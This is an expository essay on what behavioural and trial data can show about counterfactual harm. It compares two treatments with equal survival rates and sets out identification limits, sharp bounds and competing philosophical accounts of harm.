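# Which of Two Actions Is More Harmful: What Behavioural Data Can and Cannot Show

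## Two treatments with the same record and different harms

On the most widely held account, an action harms someone when it leaves that person worse off than another action would have. Finding out which of two actions is more harmful therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened, but a data set can record only what happened. This limit applies to clinical trials, hospital records and the logs of an AI system's decisions. How much such records can still establish about harm is a question in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions.

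In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use a medical example to show that two treatments can have identical survival rates and still differ in the harm they do. A disease kills half of the patients who go without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of those who take it and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction.

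Out of 100 patients on treatment 1, the treatment cures 60. The other 40 fare as they would have without it, so half of them, 20 people, recover by themselves, and 80 patients survive in total. Out of 100 patients on treatment 2, 80 live and 20 die. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%, compared with 50% without treatment.

The 20 patients who die on treatment 1 would all have died anyway, but the 20 who die on treatment 2 die of the allergy. If the allergy is equally common among patients who would and would not have recovered untreated, 10 of those 20 would have lived had the doctor done nothing. That is 10% of all patients, or one in five of those who needed no treatment. The total deaths are equal because treatment 2 also saves more people from the disease, 40 per hundred against 30 for treatment 1. Richens and colleagues assume that doctors still favour treatment 1,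 because it never kills a patient who would have recovered untreated.

### One patient, one outcome

Statisticians write Y_a for a patient's *potential outcome* under action a, which is the outcome the patient would have if the doctor took that action. Y = 1 means survival and Y = 0 means death. Action 0, no treatment, is the default action against which we measure harm. The success rate p_a is the share of patients with Y_a = 1, so p_0 is 0.5 while p_1 and p_2 are both 0.8. Treatment 2 harms a patient for whom Y_0 = 1 and Y_2 = 0.

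Nobody ever sees such a pair. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. An observer cannot record both responses of the same unit, and so cannot observe the effect of a treatment on that unit. For example, a ten-year-old who spends the year on a new arithmetic course has a test score from that course but none from the standard course. Holland contrasts this with a light switch. Someone who flicks it on and off seems to see both outcomes, but only by assuming that nothing else in the room has changed and that the first flick doesn't affect the result of the second. If the light has been flickering for no apparent reason, that assumption is no longer justified, and the observer can't know what the switch did. Trying both treatments in turn is also impossible if the first one kills the person.

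The average of the individual effects equals the difference between the two averages, so we can estimate p_2 from one group of patients and p_0 from another, then subtract to get the average effect of treatment 2, a gain of 30 percentage points. Holland called this the statistical solution. It doesn't give the effect on any particular patient, which is a serious limitation when the question is harm. Hernán and Robins (2024) illustrate this in *Causal Inference* with the 20 members of Zeus's family, all candidates for a heart transplant. Ten would die with the transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died.

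The notation Y_a also requires that a patient's outcome not depend on what other patients receive, which fails for contagious diseases, and that "treatment 2" mean one thing. Hernán and Robins note that a patient might survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after a transplant by another, in which case the patient has no single outcome "under transplant".

### A model that fixes every outcome

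The claim that treatment 2 kills ten people in a hundred who would have lived came from a description of how the disease and the treatments work. The standard form for such a description is a *structural causal model*, which is a set of equations plus random inputs. The inputs represent whatever differs between patients and isn't in the record. Once they have values, the equations determine everything else. To work out what an action would do, one replaces the equation that normally sets the action with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. Running two versions of the model with the same inputs gives both potential outcomes for the same patient, whereas a hospital can observe only one.

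In the model of Richens and colleagues each patient has three hidden traits, independent of each other. Half of patients are robust, meaning that they would recover untreated. A separate trait makes 40% resistant to treatment 1, and another makes 20% allergic to treatment 2. The equations are short. Untreated patients live if they are robust; patients on treatment 1 live if they are robust or not resistant; patients on treatment 2 live if they are not allergic. Multiplying the probabilities gives six types of patient. (Resistance makes no difference to robust patients, who need only two rows.)

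| Type of patient | Per 100 patients | No treatment (Y_0) | Treatment 1 (Y_1) | Treatment 2 (Y_2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40 | lives | lives | lives |
| Robust, allergic | 10 | lives | lives | dies |
| Not robust, not resistant, not allergic | 24 | dies | lives | lives |
| Not robust, not resistant, allergic | 6 | dies | lives | dies |
| Not robust, resistant, not allergic | 16 | dies | dies | lives |
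| Not robust, resistant, allergic | 4 | dies | dies | dies |

The survivors in each column add up to 50, 80 and 80. A trial of any size could give only these totals. The harm is visible in the rows, where the ten robust, allergic patients live without treatment but die on treatment 2. No patient who lives without treatment dies on treatment 1.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, name four groups of patients for comparing a single treatment with none. Always survivors live with or without the treatment, never survivors die either way, responders live only with it, and the harmed live only without it. Among a hundred patients, treatment 2 has 40 always survivors, 40 responders, 10 harmed and 10 never survivors, while treatment 1 has 50, 30, 0 and 20. When a patient dies on treatment 2, the doctor cannot tell whether that patient was one of the harmed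 or a never survivor. Koch and Imai stress that nobody observes which group a patient belongs to.

A table like this assumes that each patient's outcome under each treatment is settled before anyone acts. Hernán and Robins raise the possibility that chance affects the outcome at the moment of treatment. Each cell would then need a probability instead of "lives" or "dies", and it would be less clear what it means to say that a particular patient "would have lived".

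### Seeing, doing and imagining

The columns and rows of the table answer different kinds of question. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three kinds and gives everyday examples of each. Questions about association, or seeing, include "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" Questions about intervention, or doing, include "If I take an aspirin, will my headache go?" "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question, because it is about a past in which I did not take the aspirin. Courts routinely ask counterfactual questions. In a civil case, the defendant is liable if the injury would probably not have occurred without the defendant's action.

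Someone who can answer the counterfactual questions about a system can also answer the other two sorts, but not the other way round. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives the usual statement of this rule, that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

The two ordinary kinds of data belong to the lower levels. *Observational data* record what people or systems chose by themselves and what followed, and are used to answer questions about seeing. *Experimental data* record outcomes when an investigator assigned the action, usually at random, and are used to answer questions about doing. There is no third kind of data for the counterfactual questions, because it would have to record the same patient's outcome under both treatments.

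*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) works through a case in which answers at different levels of the hierarchy differ widely. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Of these, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Physicians give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and none of the others do. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

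If everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks beneficial in the hospital's records, where 74% of those who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not. This is because the patients who took it were mostly the resistant ones, who do well on it. An experiment that assigned the drug at random would show that it lowers survival by 15 percentage points.

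Even the experiment cannot answer the counterfactual questions. In the model, the drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who went without it and died. No experiment could measure that figure, because those patients are dead. The same is true of harm. In the model, 22.5% of all patients would die with the drug but live without it, and 7.5% would live with the drug but die without it. An experiment can measure the difference between these two figures, but not either figure itself.

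*Behavioural data* includes both observational and experimental data. It records actions, their circumstances and their outcomes, without access to the mechanism behind them. The data can describe the people an action affects, such as the patients above, or an agent that chooses the action. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use the term for what an observer has when they can watch an AI system's decisions and their results but cannot inspect the system's internal model of the world. Besides asking how much harm a treatment did, such an observer can ask how much harm the agent expected it to do. A medical AI could have learned all three survival rates correctly and still misestimate how many patients treatment 2 kills who would otherwise have lived.

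### Identified quantities and sharp bounds

More data would not fill this kind of gap. The economist Charles Manski says a study can fail to settle a question because of statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, or because of a problem of identification, which remains even with an infinite sample. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first stating the difference formally, in 1949.

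A quantity is *identified* when it has the same value in every causal model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin to decide who gets treatment 2, every patient takes the assigned treatment, and the hospital follows them all to the end. Eighty per cent of the treated group survive. Random assignment makes that group a fair sample of all patients, so the success rate p_2 is identified. Apart from sampling error, it is 0.8 in every model that fits the trial.

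Now suppose the hospital loses touch with 20% of its patients. Of the 80% it hears from, three quarters have recovered, which is 60% of all patients. The other 20% may all have recovered, or none of them may have, so the recovery rate for the whole group lies between 60% and 80%. Recruiting ten times as many patients would not narrow this range, because the hospital would also lose touch with ten times as many. The limits 60% and 80% are *sharp bounds*, which means they give the narrowest interval compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. An interval from 50% to 90% would also contain the true rate, but it would be wider than necessary. Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, similarly describes the general task as finding every value of a quantity that some process consistent with both the assumptions and the data could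 produce.

An extra assumption can shrink the interval to a point. If the rate is the same among patients who didn't reply as among those who did, it is exactly 75%. But that assumption may be wrong, since death may be the reason some patients didn't reply. Stronger assumptions can narrow the interval but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

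Manski points out that potential outcomes turn every study into one with missing data. A patient who took treatment 2 has a recorded Y_2 and a missing Y_0. Randomization makes the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones as a group, which is enough for the success rates, but it doesn't connect one patient's Y_0 with the same patient's Y_2. In the example, the connection came from assuming that the allergy strikes robust patients as often as the others. Survival counts cannot support that assumption. If the disease would have killed every allergic patient anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and its survival rate would still be 80%.

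## What "more harmful" means

The conclusion that treatment 2 would then harm nobody assumes that a treatment harms only patients who would have fared better without it. The allergic patients in that scenario still die of the treatment, so anyone who thinks a drug harms whoever it kills, even if the disease would have killed them the same day, will say that treatment 2 harms 20 patients in a hundred. Anyone who goes by survival rates might say it harms no one, because more patients survive with it than without it. All three views have careful defenders, and each requires different knowledge about the patients.

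### Worse off than otherwise

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, treatment 2 harms only those who would otherwise have lived. Hanna (2015) writes in *Harm* that, on this account, an event is overall harmful for someone if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. A painful injection can therefore be harmless overall if it prevents something worse. Rabenberg, in a different work also titled *Harm*, credits the philosopher Joel Feinberg with an influential version from 1986. More recently, Klocksiem (2012) defends the account in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*.

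Richens and colleagues turned the account into a formula. They replace "if the event had not occurred" with a default action that the investigator has to name, and they measure how well off people are with a utility function. Write U_a for the utility a person would get under action a, U_0 for the utility under the default, and E for the average over the population. Then

harm(a vs 0) = E[max(0, U_0 − U_a)]

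benefit(a vs 0) = E[max(0, U_a − U_0)]

Taking the maximum with zero keeps one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Suppose a drug adds three years to the lives of half its users and takes one year from the rest. Its benefit is 1.5 years per user and its harm is half a year per user. If only survival matters, the harm is the probability that Y_0 = 1 and Y_a = 0.

The same calculation works after the event. When a patient dies on treatment 2, the expected harm is the average over all patients who die on it. Ten of those 20 were robust, so the expected harm is one half, compared with zero for a survivor.

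Harm and benefit are tied together by a short piece of algebra. For any number x, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, because one of the two terms is always zero. Let x be U_a − U_0 for a single person and average over everybody:

benefit(a vs 0) − harm(a vs 0) = E[U_a] − E[U_0]

Each average on the right involves only one action, so an experiment identifies the right-hand side. For treatment 1 the identity gives 30 − 0 = 30 lives per hundred, and for treatment 2 it gives 40 − 10 = 30. Raising harm and benefit by the same amount does not change the averages. Richens and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a doctor who maximises expected utility will accept any extra harm that brings an equal extra benefit.

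### Against each other or against a default

"Treatment 2 is more harmful than treatment 1" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters a great deal for what data can show.

It may mean that we measure each treatment against the other. The harm of a against b is the benefit of b against a, since both describe people who do better under b. The identity therefore gives

harm(a vs b) − harm(b vs a) = E[U_b] − E[U_a]

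A trial with one group on each treatment is enough to determine this difference. In the example, 16 patients per hundred would live on treatment 1 and die on treatment 2, and another 16 would do the reverse, so neither treatment is more harmful. The trial would show that the two numbers are equal but not that they are 16, because any number from 0 to 20 is consistent with a survival rate of 80% on both treatments. On this reading, "more harmful" means only "worse on average".

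The sentence may also mean that we measure both treatments against a third action, such as leaving patients alone. Subtracting the identity for b from the identity for a gives

harm(a vs 0) − harm(b vs 0) = [benefit(a vs 0) − benefit(b vs 0)] − (E[U_a] − E[U_b])

An experiment can measure the expression in round brackets but not the difference in benefits, which is as hard to find as the difference in harms. With treatment 2 as a and treatment 1 as b, the equation is 10 − 0 = 40 − 30 − 0, and a trial could have given us only the final zero.

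The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose that only 15% of patients are allergic to treatment 2, so that 85% survive on it. Treatment 2 is now less harmful than treatment 1, because 12 patients per hundred would die on treatment 2 but live on treatment 1, while 17 would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2. Compared with no treatment, however, treatment 2 still kills 7.5 patients per hundred who would have recovered by themselves, while treatment 1 kills none. A doctor who worries about killing people who needed no treatment has to compare each treatment with no treatment, because the survival rates of 85% and 80% don't show how many such deaths each treatment causes.

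Comparing treatments with each other ranks them in the order of their average outcomes only because the formula weights each loss by its size. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows that counting how many people do worse can instead rank treatment A as more harmful than B, B as more harmful than C, and C as more harmful than A.

### A worse expected outcome

Some statisticians would rather define harm by quantities that an experiment can measure. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud call this *interventionist harm*. A treatment does interventionist harm to a patient if, among people with the same relevant features, the expected utility with treatment is lower than the expected utility without it:

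E[U_a | L = l] < E[U_0 | L = l]

Here L is the set of relevant features, meaning the largest set of measured characteristics for which the investigator knows whether treatment raises or lowers the average outcome, and l is this patient's values for those features. Applying the definition requires only the success rates within each identifiable group, which a large enough trial can provide.

By this standard treatment 2 does no harm, since it raises survival from 50% to 80%. But if someone invented a blood test for the allergy, giving treatment 2 to allergic patients would become an interventionist harm, because it kills them and half would survive untreated. The verdict would change because the doctor could find out more, even though the drug and the patients were the same. With a second test to show who would survive untreated, the doctor could identify exactly the patients who would live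 untreated and die on treatment 2. The interventionist and counterfactual verdicts coincide for that group. They differ when a group contains people whom nobody can yet tell apart.

On this definition, ten deaths become harms when a laboratory develops a test, which may seem odd. Sarvet and Stensrud defend the definition by appeal to medical ethics. In a standard textbook, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress hold that doctors must avoid imposing risks of harm as well as harm itself, and that when outcomes are uncertain, a doctor fails in this duty by departing from the standard of due care. A doctor who prescribes a new treatment that does as well on average as the old one meets that standard, even if the new treatment kills some patients whom the old one would have saved. So if due care is enough to satisfy "first, do no harm", the harm in that maxim can't be counterfactual harm. This argument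 shows that the doctor has done nothing wrong, but it is less convincing about harm, because people can harm each other without being to blame.

A second argument concerns US malpractice law, where courts ask whether the patient would have escaped injury "but for" the doctor's action. This test sounds counterfactual, but Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if liability requires certainty, it reduces to two facts about single actions: the patient was certain to die with treatment and certain to live without it. However, the civil standard is "probably", not certainty, so a court still needs the counterfactual probability.

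Their deepest objection is that nobody can check a claim about counterfactual harm. Nobody observes which patients a treatment has harmed, so a hospital can't compare two policies by counting those patients. A defender of the concept can answer that a quantity may be real and important even if we can only put bounds on it. Still, anyone who wants to regulate doctors or machines by the counterfactual harm they cause has to accept that no audit will ever measure it directly.

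The two definitions agree more than this dispute suggests. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove that analyses based on either definition detect harm in the same cases, where detecting harm means having data that rule out zero harm. Half of the result follows from the identity. Benefit can't be negative, so harm is at least E[U_0] − E[U_a], and a treatment that lowers average survival must kill someone who would have lived without it. If the treatment doesn't lower average survival, trial data are always compatible with no counterfactual harm. The agreement extends to trials combined with observational records, if the analyst separates patients who would have chosen the treatment from those who would not. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual logic is unnecessary for detecting harm. But their result covers only whether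 an action does any harm, and comparing two actions requires knowing how much harm each does. Neither analysis would detect harm from treatment 1 or treatment 2, so neither could show which is more harmful.

### Causing a bad outcome

On the third view, a drug harms the patients it kills, even if the disease would have killed them anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) formalises this view with two main conditions. The person must end up below a *default utility*, a benchmark that the modeller must justify. Taking the action rather than some alternative must also be an *actual cause* of the person getting that outcome rather than a better one.

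The notion of an actual cause comes from Joseph Halpern's earlier work. To test whether an action caused an outcome, one changes the action in a structural causal model and sees whether the outcome changes. One can also hold other variables at their actual values during the test, which is not allowed when testing for "but for" causes. Applying the definition therefore requires knowing both the potential outcomes and the route from action to outcome, for example whether a patient died of the allergy or of the disease.

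*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds a measure of how much harm an action does. For each alternative, the measure takes the lower of the default utility and the better outcome's utility, then subtracts the utility the person actually got. The harm is the largest of these differences. With the utility of being cured as the default, the measure gives 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2.

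These figures come from the types of patient in the example. Of the 20 patients per hundred who die on treatment 1, 16 would have lived on treatment 2, so choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2 caused their deaths. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did, and treatment 1 only let the disease run its course. All 20 deaths on treatment 2 count as harm. Ten of those patients would have lived untreated, and six more would have lived on treatment 1. The last four would have died in any case, but on treatment 2 the allergy killed them.

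| Account | Treatment 1, harmed per 100 | Treatment 2, harmed per 100 | What one must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, with no treatment as default | 0 | 10 | How often the same patient would live untreated and die treated |
| Interventionist, with no test for the hidden traits | none | none | Success rates in each identifiable group |
| Causal, with being cured as default utility | 16 | 20 | Outcomes under every available action, and how each death came about |

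### When something else would have done the same damage

People disagree about treatment 2 mainly because of the ten patients in a hundred who were allergic and not robust. The drug kills each of them before the disease can. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, and many regard it as the most serious problem for the counterfactual account.

In the usual example, from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him had he been alive, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack didn't harm him. Beckers and colleagues find that absurd, and their definition avoids it by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. They also describe a military drone that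 bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it, and hardly anyone would say that the drone did the refugees no harm.

Defenders of the counterfactual account have several replies. Klocksiem holds that the comparison shifts with context, as it does in other "what if" statements, so the relevant alternative need not be the one in which the cannonball strikes. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, revises the account to deal with these cases. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, attributes the problem to judging every act by the same criterion, and instead gives priority to the alternatives that bear on the question the situation raises. But De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, rejects Hanna's defence of the account and argues that we judge these cases using ideas about well-being that the account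 leaves out.

Richens and colleagues reply with a *path-specific* version of their formula. For example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Alice's theft both takes Bob's clubs and stops Eve from taking them. To isolate the first effect, the formula compares what happened with a case in which Alice leaves Bob alone and Eve still does nothing, as she actually did. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so the theft did *direct harm* even though its *total harm*, counting all its effects, is zero.

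The same method applies to treatment 2. If the model has a separate variable for death from the disease, we can hold that variable at its actual value, "no", for every patient killed by the allergy. All 20 of them would then have survived without treatment, so the direct harm of treatment 2 is 20 per hundred, compared with a total harm of 10 per hundred.

Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller can now choose whichever kind of harm gives the desired answer, and they ask for a principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues respond with two stories that have identical equations. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob and thereby prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Most people would say that the theft harmed Bob and the shot did not. No formula based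 only on the equations and the utilities can give both answers, so Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to spare him the torture. This seems a fair answer to the demand for a single formula, but it leaves much of the judgement to the person who picks the paths, and until someone has picked them there is no definite quantity to estimate from data.

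They also argue that the causal account goes wrong in the opposite direction. An officer stands on a riverbank while one of his soldiers is drowning. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer had swum out, the second would not have fired either, and the soldier would have lived. The officer's decision was therefore an actual cause of the death, so on the causal account it harmed the soldier, even though no rescue could have succeeded. The same step of holding a threat at its actual value gave the right answer about Batman.

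Beckers and colleagues have a stricter notion, *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. The officer's decision still counts as strict harm, because the soldier dies either way and so the alternative is no worse.

### Failing to help

On the counterfactual account, merely failing to do someone a favour also seems to count as harming them. For example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account, taken literally, implies that Batman harmed him.

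The problem mostly disappears with an explicit default. Richens and colleagues take keeping the clubs as the default action when nobody has a duty to hand them over, so keeping them does no harm, because an action can't do worse than itself. If the owner is a shop assistant whose customer has already paid, handing them over becomes the default and keeping them is a harm. Beckers and colleagues reach similar verdicts by changing the default utility. They compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, with one who leaves no tip in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure is the same in both cases, but they judge that only the American waiter is harmed.

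The same reasoning distinguishes a bystander from a doctor. If a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies, the default is not to treat, so the harm is zero and the passer-by has only failed to benefit the patient. Richens and colleagues note that this failure may still be morally appalling. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, the default is to give it, even though the patients and the physical events are the same. Measured against that default, withholding treatment causes 30 deaths per hundred patients that treatment 1 would have prevented, and a patient who died untreated had a 60% chance of being one whom it would have saved.

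Klocksiem later proposed a different solution, which distinguishes between there being harm and an agent having *done* harm. On this view, Robin's lack of golf clubs could be a harm that Batman didn't do. In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this solution.

A default utility can wrongly classify an action as harmful where a default action would not. Richens and colleagues add a thief to the golf story. Alice keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. To count the robbery as a harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Alice's decision to keep the clubs was also a cause of the robbery, so by that standard she harmed Bob too. Choosing a default action for each person avoids this result, because Alice's default is to keep her own clubs.

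### Who chooses the default

Critics object that these solutions depend heavily on the default. Beckers and colleagues consider a doctor who prescribes the standard medication to a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default is what the guidelines recommend, the doctor took the default action and by definition did no harm, yet the drug clearly left the patient worse off. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline for comparison and does not imply moral approval. Someone who asks whether the drug hurt the patient wants to compare taking it with taking no drug, and against that baseline the harm is positive.

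But using no treatment as the default also has a drawback. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues observe that a hospital which treated nobody would then harm nobody, and so would look better than one that used treatment 2. This is an objection to minimising counterfactual harm alone, whereas Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a weighted harm from expected utility. With the numbers in the example, treatment 2 is then better than doing nothing unless a death caused by treatment counts more than four times as much as a life saved by it.

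The causal account needs no default action because it compares an action with every available alternative, but this is a demanding standard. Treatment 1 harms 16 patients per hundred only because treatment 2 would have saved them, and no doctor could have known which patients those were. Richens and colleagues object that medicine doesn't normally measure a drug's risks this way. Investigators compare patients on the drug with a control group, and if another drug would have suited some patients better, they call the first drug less effective for those patients, not harmful.

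People can also disagree about which alternatives were available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that meets a stationary vehicle on a motorway. The car will hit the vehicle in eight seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him far more. If the only options were the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob insists that the car could also have alerted him, and that he would then have swerved round the vehicle unhurt. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him. The disagreement is about what the car could have done and how well Bob drives, which the definition can't resolve.

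Some philosophers conclude that harm is always relative to an alternative. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* attributes this view to Alastair Norcross, who thinks it makes sense to say that one act leaves a person worse off than another particular act would have, but not that an act harms the person without qualification. Eggleston defends the ordinary, unqualified notion. Richens and colleagues come close to Norcross when they say that "was this action harmful?" has no general answer until someone supplies a baseline. The relative view has a clear advantage for anyone working with data, because changing the default from no treatment to standard care changes which pair of potential outcomes matters, and so changes the quantity to be identified from the data.

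### Doing without the comparison

A more sweeping objection is that there is often no fact about what would have happened. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the LSE philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would otherwise have been better off nor that they wouldn't have been. This would also affect the formula. If chance decides a patient's fate at the moment of treatment, each action still has a probability of survival, but the share of patients who would live under one action and die under the other depends on a further assumption about how the two chance events are linked.

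Non-comparative accounts avoid such questions. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that an action harms someone if it causes them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This account is simple and matches much everyday use. Pre-emption is also less of a problem for it, because death is bad whatever else was about to happen. Richens and colleagues object that the word "cause" brings counterfactuals back in. They add that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings does harm, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

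Matthew Hanser defines harm as an event in which a person loses some quantity of a basic good, or is prevented from gaining it. Records of a patient's health before and after treatment could show such a loss without information about any unobserved outcome. But they would not show whether the treatment or the disease caused it, and Richens and colleagues reject the account for that reason. A doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know which losses each would cause, which Hanser's definition does not address.

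## Why outcome data usually leave the ranking open

A trial that compares a treatment with no treatment measures the success rates p_0 and p_a. Simple arithmetic on these rates gives limits on the amount of harm, but not the exact amount.

H_a is the counterfactual harm of action a, measured against no treatment. When the outcome is either good (1) or bad (0), H_a is the probability that a patient would have a good outcome without treatment (Y_0 = 1) and a bad one under action a (Y_a = 0). These two potential outcomes sort patients into a two-by-two table of always survivors, responders, the harmed and never survivors.

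| | Lives under a | Dies under a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | always survivors: p_0 − H_a | harmed: H_a | p_0 |
| Dies untreated | responders: p_a − p_0 + H_a | never survivors: 1 − p_a − H_a | 1 − p_0 |
| Total | p_a | 1 − p_a | 1 |

The trial gives only the totals. Once we pick a value for H_a, subtraction gives the other three cells, and none of them can be negative. The always survivors require H_a to be at most p_0, the never survivors require it to be at most 1 − p_a, and the responders require it to be at least p_0 − p_a. Since H_a can't be negative either,

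max(0, p_0 − p_a) ≤ H_a ≤ min(p_0, 1 − p_a)

A treatment that lowers survival by 15 percentage points harms at least 15 in every 100 patients. The share harmed cannot exceed the share who would have survived without the treatment or the share who die with it. These bounds are sharp because any H_a between them gives a table with no negative entries, and a population with those proportions would produce exactly the trial's results. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) proves sharp bounds on several such quantities when observational records are available as well as an experiment.

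Bareinboim and colleagues used the example of a drug for patients with high blood pressure to separate the levels of the causal hierarchy. In their model, 40% of patients survive without the drug and 25% survive with it, so a trial would bound the share of patients harmed between 15% and 40%. The true share in the model is 22.5%.

The width of the interval equals the smallest of p_0, 1 − p_0, p_a and 1 − p_a. A trial therefore determines the harm exactly only when one of the two actions has the same outcome for everyone. For instance, if the disease kills every untreated patient, the treatment can harm nobody. The interval is widest when both success rates are one half, and the harm can then be anything from 0 to 50 per hundred.

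### Two treatments, each with a harm between 0 and 20

For treatments 1 and 2, the untreated success rate is 0.5 and the treated rate is 0.8. Both intervals run from 0 to 0.2. Here are three populations that fit the trial of either treatment.

| Patients per 100 | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always survivors | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Harmed | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Responders | 30 | 40 | 50 |
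| Never survivors | 20 | 10 | 0 |

In every column, 50 patients live untreated and 80 live with treatment. Treatment 2 does the least harm if the allergy strikes only patients whom the disease would have killed, and the most if it strikes only robust ones. The least-harm column for treatment 1 is the original story, in which the drug either cures a patient or does nothing. But the survival counts would be the same if the drug cured everyone the disease would have killed and poisoned two in five of the others. We reject that possibility because we were told how treatment 1 works, which we couldn't have learned from a trial that counts survivors.

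The middle column shows the model that Richens and colleagues use for treatment 2. Its harm of 10 per hundred is 0.5 × 0.2, which assumes that a patient's outcome with treatment is independent of the outcome without it. They prove that such a model exists for any set of success rates. They also show how to change the harm of one action without changing any success rate or the harm of any other action. In the two-by-two table, this means moving equal numbers of always survivors and never survivors into the harmed and the responders, or the reverse, which leaves the row and column totals unchanged.

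A larger trial doesn't help, because the problem is identification, not statistical imprecision. With more patients, we can estimate the ends of the interval more precisely, but the ends don't get closer together. In another work with the main title *Probabilities of Causation*, Li, Mao and Pearl discuss how many patients are needed to estimate the ends well.

### When a trial can prove that one action harms more

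Even if we can't learn either amount of harm, we might still learn which is greater. Suppose a trial has three groups, one untreated, one on a and one on b. Action a is provably more harmful than b, with no treatment as the common default, if the lowest possible harm from a exceeds the highest possible harm from b:

max(0, p_0 − p_a) > min(p_0, 1 − p_b)

The right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side has to be p_0 − p_a. That number can't exceed p_0, so it has to exceed 1 − p_b. Rearranging gives

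p_0 + p_b − p_a > 1

This settles the ranking when the condition holds. When the condition fails, the two intervals touch or overlap, but we might still be able to rank the actions if the two harms are linked. Both involve the same patients' untreated outcomes, so a high value of H_a might force H_b to be high too.

Any value of H_a in its interval is compatible with any value of H_b in its own. Each value, together with the trial's success rates, determines a two-by-two table for its action, and the two tables have the same row totals, p_0 and 1 − p_0. We can build a population that fits both tables by drawing each patient's outcomes under a and b separately at random. Patients who would live untreated get outcomes in the proportions of each table's first row, and patients who would die untreated get outcomes in the proportions of the second. In this population Y_a and Y_b are independent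 given Y_0, and all three success rates match the trial. Therefore a is provably more harmful than b exactly when every value in H_a's interval exceeds every value in H_b's, which happens when p_0 + p_b − p_a > 1.

For treatments 1 and 2 the sum is only 0.5. To see how little the trial settles, take the most harm for treatment 1 and the least for treatment 2:

| Patients per 100 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
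|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | lives | lives | lives |
| 20 | lives | dies | lives |
| 30 | dies | lives | lives |
| 20 | dies | lives | dies |

The numbers of survivors are again 50, 80 and 80, but treatment 1 now kills 20 patients who would have recovered without treatment, and treatment 2 kills none. This reverses the original ranking.

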